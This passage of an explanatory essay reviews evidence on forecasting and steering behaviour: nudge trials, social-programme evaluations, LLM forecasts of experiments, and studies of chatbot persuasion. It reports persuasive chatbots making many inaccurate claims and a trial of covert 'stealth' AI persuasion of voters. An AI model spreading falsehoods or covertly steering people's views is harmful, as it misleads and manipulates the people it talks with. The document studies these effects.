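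DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the nudge units' results. Most forecasts were too high, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated. They had probably seen many trials fail, including ones that journals never published. This suggests that feedback can make forecasters more accurate.

The smaller effect is still useful. A letter that raises the response rate by 1.4 percentage points and goes to a million people produces 14,000 extra responses, often very cheaply. But *Scaling Nudges* (2025) reports that early enthusiasm for the field has cooled, citing inconsistent results between trials and growing doubts about whether such methods can change behaviour in ways that matter.

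### The iron law

More ambitious programmes have a worse reputation. In 1987, the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "Iron Law of Evaluation", under which researchers who assess a large social programme should expect, on average, to find no effect. *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* describes Rossi's laws as a deliberate and humorous overstatement. In *Iron Law Reconsidered*, Rossi later called his 1987 paper a source of "considerable embarrassment" because people so often misunderstood and misused it. He had also proposed a "Zinc Law", under which only programmes likely to fail get evaluated, since nobody pays to test an obvious success. If that is even partly true, trials make social programmes in general look weaker than they are.

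Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, revives the pessimistic case with evidence from criminal justice. A 2006 review had collected 122 randomised trials of measures such as counselling, job training, boot camps and intensive probation, all from the previous half-century and each with at least 100 people. Only 29 (24%) found a significant improvement. Stevenson argues that small samples can't explain this. If the programmes had worthwhile effects and each trial had even a 40% chance of detecting one, about 49 trials should have found a significant improvement.

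These figures don't support a literal iron law, though. If no programme had any effect, about three of the 122 trials would have shown a significant improvement by chance, and about 61 would have shown some improvement, significant or not. The actual numbers were 29 and 77. Some of the excess must be due to failed trials that nobody wrote up, but only a very large number of them could explain all of it.

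Stevenson's evidence on repeated trials is more worrying for an adviser, because it concerns the programmes that had looked best:

- **Arrest for domestic violence.** In Minneapolis, suspects whom police arrested at once reoffended much less over the next six months than those who got advice or an order to leave. Only one of six later trials found a significant benefit.
- **Swift, mild punishment on probation.** A trial in Hawaii reported large reductions in drug use and time in jail, and about 160 places adopted the method. Trials at five other sites found no detectable improvement.
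- **Teaching teenagers to "think slow".** A Chicago programme cut arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%. For later groups of teenagers the effect was close to zero, perhaps because the programme had grown and its counsellors were less skilled.

Stevenson concludes that the social world is full of "stabilizers", forces that push people back towards the path they were already on. "Cascades", in which a small change sets off larger ones, are rare. Song markets seem to be different, because a few early downloads can grow into a lasting lead.

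A life can be both hard to predict and hard to change deliberately. Illness, layoffs and chance introductions may greatly change a man's income, while a ten-week course has almost no effect on it. An adviser therefore shouldn't take unpredictability as a reason to hope that a small intervention will have large effects.

Stevenson says the claim doesn't cover medicine, direct effects such as feeding hungry people, or reforms too sweeping for a trial. It applies best to programmes that rely on a long chain of consequences. Suppose job training gets work for 20 extra people in every 100, the work leads to stable housing for 30% of those 20, and the housing keeps 30% of the people housed out of prison. The training then keeps fewer than 2 people in every 100 out of prison. If about 40% would otherwise have returned to prison, a trial would need more than 11,000 people in each group to have a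 good chance of detecting this effect.

### Replies, and some effects that lasted

The online magazine Vital City asked about a dozen social scientists to respond to Stevenson, and Conversable Economist's *Pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024) collects several of the replies. Few of these respondents dispute that most trials have disappointing results.

In Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, Glied objects to blaming the social world when interventions fail, because most new ideas fail in every field. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics investigate before human trials reach the market. Social problems are also very old, so earlier generations have probably adopted most of the cheap solutions. The solutions still to be found will mostly have modest effects, which small trials miss. Early studies of health insurance generally found no effect on deaths,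 but two later ones, with over 4 million and nearly 9 million people, found convincing reductions.

In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, Chalfin asks why a 5% or 10% improvement shouldn't count. He lists measures that have succeeded repeatedly, including police patrols at crime hot spots, better street lighting, the clean-up of vacant lots and summer jobs. Several of these change places rather than people's characters. Tabarrok argues in Vital City's *It’s Hard to Change People* that if people have already done the best they can within their constraints, a programme that changes the constraints may still work.

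Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* criticises Stevenson for relying on a 2006 review and mentions dozens of newer trials with good results. But these come from newsletters that catalogued successes, so they can't show how often programmes succeed. Its other argument, that negative results are useful, is stronger, because advisers benefit from knowing what not to recommend. Such results have helped to end harmful programmes such as Scared Straight, which took teenagers into prisons to frighten them and increased their offending. Vital City's *Causal Research* likewise counts the failed replications of the Minneapolis experiment as a success, because many jurisdictions then adopted more nuanced policies on arrest.

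Stevenson describes several effects that have lasted for years. In one large American experiment, families received help to move out of very poor neighbourhoods. Children who moved before they were 13 later earned more and were more likely to attend college, though they were arrested no less often. Two early trials of free preschool for poor children reported gains that continued into adulthood, although a reanalysis found clear benefits only for girls. Results from the much larger Head Start programme have been mixed, perhaps because about a third of the children in its comparison group went to another preschool.

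Summer jobs for teenagers are the best example of a success that other cities could repeat. In Chicago, the jobs cut violent crime by 43% over 16 months, and trials in Boston, New York and Philadelphia also found less involvement with the justice system. But the jobs didn't raise later wages or improve education on average, so someone who recommended them as a way to launch a career would have predicted the wrong benefit.

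### Can language models forecast an experiment?

If experts' forecasts are noisy and trials are slow, a language model might be a useful substitute. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran the first large test, using OpenAI's GPT-4, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 70 survey experiments in which random groups of Americans had read different texts and then answered questions. They had the model simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans after reading each text, and used the difference between the groups' simulated answers as its forecast. The forecasts correlated at 0.85 with 476 measured effects, and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of one complex experiment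 and found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

Forecasts can correlate highly with true effects and still be far off. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect. An adviser using those forecasts would pick the right message but expect four times its true effect. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2024 work, reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. Its correlations were also lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

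Simulated people can also give realistic answers without showing how an intervention would change them, as the title *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of real people support a policy, and an advertisement raises this to 63%. A model that predicts 60% support with or without the advertisement is close to the true level of support but misses the effect entirely. The same caution applies to *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, in which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies the model had never seen, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than before the training. This is a real improvement in predicting answers, but it doesn't directly measure how well the model predicts effects.

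The strongest evidence is from November 2026. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave newer models the public plans of economic experiments and asked for the size of each effect, with no access to the web. One question was how much certain pricing offers would raise the probability that a visitor to a shop bought something. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its stated knowledge cutoff, and excluded papers with signs of earlier disclosure. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The most recent part, 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, allows a comparison of all the models:

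| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

The errors are in squared standard deviations of the outcome. The squared error of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, was 39% lower than that from guessing the average of the other papers. That is an R² of roughly 0.39, about twice the best score for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. The two tasks are very different, but the contrast fits the argument that the average effect of an action can be easier to foresee than one person's future. The table is also evidence against a strict iron law, under which "always zero" would be the best forecast.

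Each model also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. An adviser could therefore use the ranges to decide which ideas need a trial first. Overestimation was also milder than with GPT-4. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was higher by 0.10, the result was higher by about 0.086 on average.

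Astra's median error was only 0.053 standard deviations, but most effects are also small. Some of the error is sampling noise in the experiments themselves. With that noise removed, the typical (root mean squared) error was about 0.12 standard deviations, while the typical effect was about 0.20. The forecasts were much better than nothing but still missed by more than half the size of a typical effect, largely because the models got a few papers badly wrong.

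The test also suited the models in some ways, because researchers had already chosen an intervention, an outcome and a population and described them in detail. Forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer, and few clients give an adviser a plan that detailed. Vivalt compared the models with simple rules and past studies, so the results don't show how human experts would have done on the same questions. It is hard to rule out completely that results leaked into the training data, but the models still beat the average of other papers when Vivalt removed the papers the models had forecast best.

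### Who should get the help?

Even a perfect forecast of an intervention's average effect would not show whom to help, because the people most at risk may not be the ones who gain most. In New York, the students least likely to apply for financial aid were also the least likely to respond to a reminder.

The people most at risk aren't always the ones an intervention helps most. In the neighbourhood experiment, moving seems to have slightly harmed children who were teenagers at the time, so a housing office that gave priority to families with teenagers in trouble would have missed those who gained most. Summer jobs didn't raise later employment on average, but Stevenson cites an analysis in which they did for younger participants who were engaged at school. In criminal justice, however, risk can be a sensible guide. *The Case for Optimism* describes research in which low-risk offenders became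 more likely to reoffend when courts sent them to residential programmes instead of ordinary supervision.

An adviser therefore has to measure how effects differ between people, which takes far more data than measuring risk. Every pupil's record shows whether that pupil graduated, so researchers can use all the records to estimate risk. But they can estimate a tutor's effect only by comparing groups of pupils with and without a tutor, and these comparisons get much noisier when researchers split the groups into smaller ones.

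In a trial where half of n people get help and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average effect is 2/√n. If half the people are at high risk and half at low risk, the standard error of the *difference* between the two groups' effects is 4/√n, twice as large. With 1,600 people, these are 0.05 and 0.10. An average effect of 0.2 would be clear, but a difference of 0.1 between the groups' effects would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting that difference as clearly as the average effect would take 25,600 people, 16 times as many and far more than most trials have.

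Language models may not fill this gap soon. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. An adviser would need to predict an interaction to know whether a method that works on average will suit an anxious 17-year-old. GPT-4 is now an old model. Vivalt's questions included some effects for subgroups, but the main results don't separate these from the rest.

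Risk scores can still help if people know how to respond to them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which early-warning systems in schools reduced chronic absence and course failure. Wisconsin's system, which may have had no effect on graduation, gave schools no rules for acting on its scores. Liu and colleagues report that the state also didn't systematically collect data on how schools responded. The state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 and could use each new year's data to predict who was likely to drop out. But without a record of which pupils got a tutor, a mentor or a call home, it couldn't begin to work out which of these kept pupils in school.

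## How far has AI advice moved people towards a chosen outcome?

Unlike Wisconsin's schools, researchers who test AI advice record who received which advice and what happened next. In their experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot has moved opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, and has persuaded many people to sign a petition or give away part of a small bonus. Most of the change in opinion fades within months. Effects on people's later lives have been small, mixed or too weak to detect.

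### Opposite goals in the same election

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues that amounts to the reversal test. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose whether it argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

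A conversation raised support for the candidate the chatbot promoted by 2 to 3 points on average, and most of the movement came from people who had opposed that candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) instead reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. In both accounts, voters moved towards the candidate they had opposed, but the accounts differ on which side moved further.

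David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than expected from campaign advertisements. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opponents by about ten points. The chatbot also shifted views by ten points or more when it argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Harris long before, and had thought much less about psychedelics.

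The number of votes such a shift would change depends on how many people are near the middle of the scale. If voters were evenly spread along it, a shift of 3 points would move about 3% past the midpoint, and a shift of 10 points about 10%. If most were near the two ends, far fewer would cross. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand as saying that about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a change in how they meant to vote. These figures don't show how people actually voted. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also points out that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Voters outside an experiment might not know this.

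### Facts, true and false

A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes chatbots persuasive, using 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues and leaned left about as often as right. The models raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

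Personal information added only 0.43 points across all the methods used. In some versions, the model saw the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers also trained models on nine further facts about each person, such as age and party. The persuader could therefore move the average opinion without knowing much about individual participants.

The content of the argument mattered more. Telling a model just to be persuasive produced a shift of 8.3 points, while telling it to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6. Across the eight strategies the researchers tried, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

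Many of those claims were false. The researchers checked them with another language model, which largely agreed with professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% as accurate overall. But when they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation for an average version.

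The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up its evidence, it became no more persuasive. Rand explained in Science News that a chatbot that has to keep supplying facts will "run out of good ones". In the election experiments, the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, yet those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries. A campaign can therefore move opinion the way it wants and misinform its audience without intending to.

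### Ten months later

Researchers have since tested newer models against competitive debaters and people who argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in Britain with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

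The AI's lead over the debaters apparently came from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, though they had also coached the debaters in the meantime.

Success with any one person remained uncertain, even for the AI, the best persuader in the experiment. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

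The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. Their results extend the earlier studies' follow-ups, which stopped at one month:

| Aim of the conversation | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a US candidate (Lin and colleagues) | 2 to 3 points | about a third left after a month |
| Views on British policy, GPT-4o (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | about 10 points | 36% to 42% left after a month |
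| Views on British policy, several models (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| The same views, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be chance |
| Charity donation out of a £1 bonus, AI | 21 pence | none detectable after 4.5 months |

The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If it shrank by 60% every month, 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten, but about 14% was left in the newer study. This comparison combines different models and issues, and the 95% interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the remainder could be anywhere from close to zero to a quarter of the original. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

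### From opinions to actions

People may agree with a petition but never sign it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models promote eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, in conversations of about seven minutes. Participants counted as signing only if they went to another website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Almost 15,000 people took part in two experiments. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

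These effects are large compared with the 1.4-point effect of a typical government nudge, but they still leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Suppose 30% of people would sign after a neutral chat and 50% after a persuasive one. If half of the participants had each kind of chat, the type of chat would explain about 4% of the variation in who signed.

Signing a petition takes a minute or two and costs nothing, and some evidence suggests that people are harder to persuade when the task takes more effort. In the first experiment, participants could earn money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

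The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, these correlations are weak evidence on their own, since a true correlation of 0.5 could easily have produced either. Comparing the strategies is more informative. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the model could combine every strategy.

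One reason may be that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that wants action can therefore do well by finding and prompting sympathisers, much as the reminders in New York helped most with students who were already fairly likely to apply for aid. If the campaign chooses a chatbot by how much it changes opinions, it may not choose the one that gets the most people to act.

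The AI's largest lead over professionals was in fundraising. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on their donations. The charity still benefits from the first donation, but the fading matters more if it wants to turn someone into a regular donor.

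### Following advice and feeling better

In all these experiments, the persuader chose the goal. A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is closer to ordinary advice because the participants brought their own problems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

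Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. Among those with very severe problems, 62% reported following it, so people were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, a small gain, as in the political experiments.

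The 75.6% overstates the chatbot's influence. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, although nobody had asked it to give any. Some people in both groups may have done what they were going to do anyway, or overestimated how closely they followed the advice. The trial varied how the chatbot gave advice, but what it advised depended on the conversation, so the trial can't show how far a chatbot could direct what people do. To test this, researchers could have it recommend one of two equally sensible actions at random, such as joining a sports club or taking an evening class, and count how many people do the one it recommended.

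Most people presumably want advice to improve their lives, but the trial found no benefit to wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower wellbeing than those who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 on a combined score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. About 6% to 8% of people in every group had crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety since the start, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a minority either.

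The trial rules out a large benefit over a chat about hobbies, but it is a weak test of whether the advice was good. Wellbeing rose by 0.11 more among people who followed the advice than among those who didn't. The advice may not have caused all of that difference, because people ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better. Even if it did, talking about a personal issue raised the share who followed advice by only 16 percentage points, so the average benefit would be 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is well inside the trial's margin of error. Good advice that changes what one person in six does can barely change the average, just as job training can get people into work without noticeably reducing the number who return to prison.

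### The same adviser, opposite results

Business advice has a clearer target, because owners can measure their revenues and profits. From May to November 2023, researchers gave half of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The businesses included food stalls, farms and car washes, as the researchers explain in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, and 80% of the owners had never used such a tool. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenues and profits.

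That average seems to combine opposite effects on stronger and weaker businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a working version of the same paper by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports that owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by just over 15%, while those who were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off than similar owners without the adviser. If the two groups were equally large, the average gain would be only 3.5%, which would be hard to detect among the ordinary ups and downs of 640 small businesses. The difference between the two groups' effects is also uncertain. Its standard error would be about 0.16 standard deviations before any adjustment for earlier results, by the formula for comparing effects between two halves of a trial.

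Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. Suppose the adviser suggests cutting prices, advertising and adding a new product. An owner who knows that her customers care about quality will ignore the first suggestion, while another may cut his prices and lose money on every sale. This matters for steering because the adviser has the same aim in both cases, but the outcome depends on a judgement it leaves to the owner. An adviser that checked the takings a week later could notice the loss and correct it, but only if the owner kept reporting results.

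Two longer trials of health advice also had conflicting results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports on an app called Flourish, which participants used about three and a half days a week for six weeks. Their positive feelings exceeded those of a control group by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. If feelings follow a bell curve, a random app user would have felt better at six weeks than a random member of the control group 59% of the time. The participants rated their own feelings while they still had the app, so the trial doesn't show what happens after they stop using it.

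*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, run in mid-2024 with the models available then. Participants logged their meals every day and messaged the chatbot at least five times a week, so it had regular information about what they ate, which is more feedback than most advisers get. Even so, the features based on a language model had little or no effect on diet, emotional wellbeing or engagement.

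### Small effects on very many people

A small effect can add up across a large group if everyone in the group really receives it, as with a letter to a million taxpayers. But the experiments measured the effect of AI only on paid volunteers who spent a whole conversation on one subject, so the 1.9 points left after several months may not hold for the more than a billion people who use AI.

Getting people to take part in such a conversation may be the hardest step. In one recent experiment, researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters to invite them to join a study on an AI platform, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. A campaign that offered voters a chatbot might do no better, but a company whose assistant people already use every day would not have this problem.

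The total effect also depends on whether chatbots push everyone in the same direction. In the US election experiment, the two chatbots moved voters by similar amounts in opposite directions. If rival campaigns reached equally many people with equally good chatbots, most of their influence would cancel out, even though each chatbot would pass the reversal test. The effects of a single assistant with a consistent slant would not cancel each other out in this way. In both cases, the net effect depends on what the conversation replaces, which could be a misleading advertisement, a talk with a friend or nothing.

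### Does repetition add up?

Monthly conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. The effect is 10 points after the first conversation and 14 after the second. It eventually levels off, reaching about 16.7 points after each conversation and falling to about 6.7 before the next.

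The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and the only long political trial gives little support for that. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) followed the 4,423 voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who had accepted an email invitation. The researchers paid them for each of the eight weeks in which they held at least ten conversations, so someone who earned every payment held at least 80. The conversations had little effect on their political views. In each arm, 81% answered the final survey, so dropouts are unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

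Eighty conversations with a hidden persuader had a smaller effect on people's views than nine minutes of open argument had in Britain. Secrecy may be the reason, because a hidden persuader can't fill the conversation with facts about immigration when the user wants help with something else. American voters in an election year may also have firmer views than people answering questions about an unfamiliar policy. The result is reassuring about covert influence on political opinions over two months, but it doesn't show what happens when people ask for advice and want to follow it.

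A chatbot's influence may grow with use, at least at first. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Their stated willingness to accept its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, or roughly 0.3 from the first day to the last. They also felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent. The increase also occurred with a chatbot that remembered nothing, so personalisation was not the cause. On the first day, people who talked to the personalised versions were less willing to take advice. One of those versions had no memories to use yet, only instructions to personalise, so people may have been reacting to its manner.

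Over the same five days, participants in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot had received a summary of a long questionnaire about them. An assistant might therefore gain influence over the years partly because its users consult fewer people who would disagree with it. But everyone in this experiment talked to a chatbot, so some of the change could come from taking part in a study or answering the same questions every day. The rise in willingness must also level off, because the rating scale has a maximum, but five days are too few to show where.

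## Will more capable AI predict and steer society better?

The chatbots in these experiments will soon be out of date. Their successors may predict and persuade much better, or run into limits that skilled people have already nearly reached. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such limits exist. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

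Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far exceed people at chess, where speed matters. But they think forecasting and persuasion have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit. Lundberg and colleagues made a weaker claim about children's grades, that the error was irreducible only given a particular set of records.

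Even when an outcome is mostly chance, people may miss much of what is predictable. If the best possible forecasts had an R² of 0.4 and experts reached 0.2, a machine could double the experts' score and still leave most of the variation unexplained. How much AI can improve on human forecasts therefore depends on how close people already are to the limit, and we can't infer that from a high level of randomness alone.

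### Why chaos limits forecasts

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even a machine with unlimited computing power could not make long-range forecasts of a chaotic system. Every forecast starts from imperfect measurements, and in a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages for the same place.

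Let e be the error at the start, E the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and d the time in which errors double. After a time t the error is e × 2^(t/d), so the forecast remains useful for

T = d × log₂(E/e)

If forecast errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more finely extends the forecast by about ten days (log₂ 1,000). Another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten. Heninger (2023) calculates that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces, and measuring the ball's position a thousand times more finely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

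The limit may be even stricter for the atmosphere. Palmer (2024), a climate physicist, writes that there seems to be a fixed horizon beyond which nobody can predict, however small the initial uncertainty. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster. If halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day, halving it again adds half a day, and each further halving adds half as much as the last, then no number of halvings can extend the forecast by more than two days.

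Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would have more trouble controlling a person precisely over the long term, because it could not foresee how that person would respond.

### Does the rule apply to societies?

Using the rule requires a doubling time. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives one for epileptic seizures, during which errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Measurements a thousand times finer would therefore extend a seizure forecast by three to five seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic. The paper gives no doubling time for societies, and nobody seems to have measured one. Traffic flow can be chaotic, but in financial markets it is hard to tell chaos from noise, and any pattern would probably disappear once traders began to profit from it.

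Social uncertainty doesn't always grow, either. Song markets, unlike the weather, become easier to forecast once early luck has had its effect. The forces that Stevenson calls stabilizers also shrink small disturbances. A riot or a bank run may behave more like the weather, so the rule could apply to only some social events.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented planning, people couldn't plan either. People can plan because much of the world is regular, and we can't use chaos theory to work out how many regularities they have missed. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that a good plan can also avoid depending on unpredictable things. A city can build a flood barrier without knowing the date of the next flood.

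AI Impacts accepts that someone might control a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead, provided they can act on it in the same ways as the disturbances do, before the errors grow large. These are much the same conditions as in the experiments on controlling chaos. AI Impacts thinks complete control of a brain is impossible because some of the disturbances are the size of atoms. But most advisers have much easier goals, such as getting more students to renew their financial aid.

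The horizon rule is therefore a serious obstacle mainly to plans that have to be right years in advance.

### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting contests provide more direct evidence of how AI compares with people. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, entrants estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. The AI forecasts are compared with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests.

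The basic measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, coded as 1 or 0. ForecastBench now converts it into an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect forecasts score 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. The index is simply 100 minus the typical error in percentage points.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. By early July 2026, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, superforecasters had an index of 69.3 and the company's own Foresight-v3, in fourth place, had 67.7. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 31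 percentage points for the superforecasters and 32 for the model.

Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, meaning only that no statistically significant difference was found. If DeepMind's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 14% of the time. For Cassi's system, the highest-ranked AI entry, the figure was 41%.

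Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so their current score is partly a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts it.

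Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem. Ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots during the same season, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that do best on the remaining questions and compares their combined forecast with that of the Pros. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of one ratio, the bots' probability for what happened divided by the Pros'. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower. The latest figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December:

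| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is practically a tie, but Wilson's figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could be about 6 points better. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

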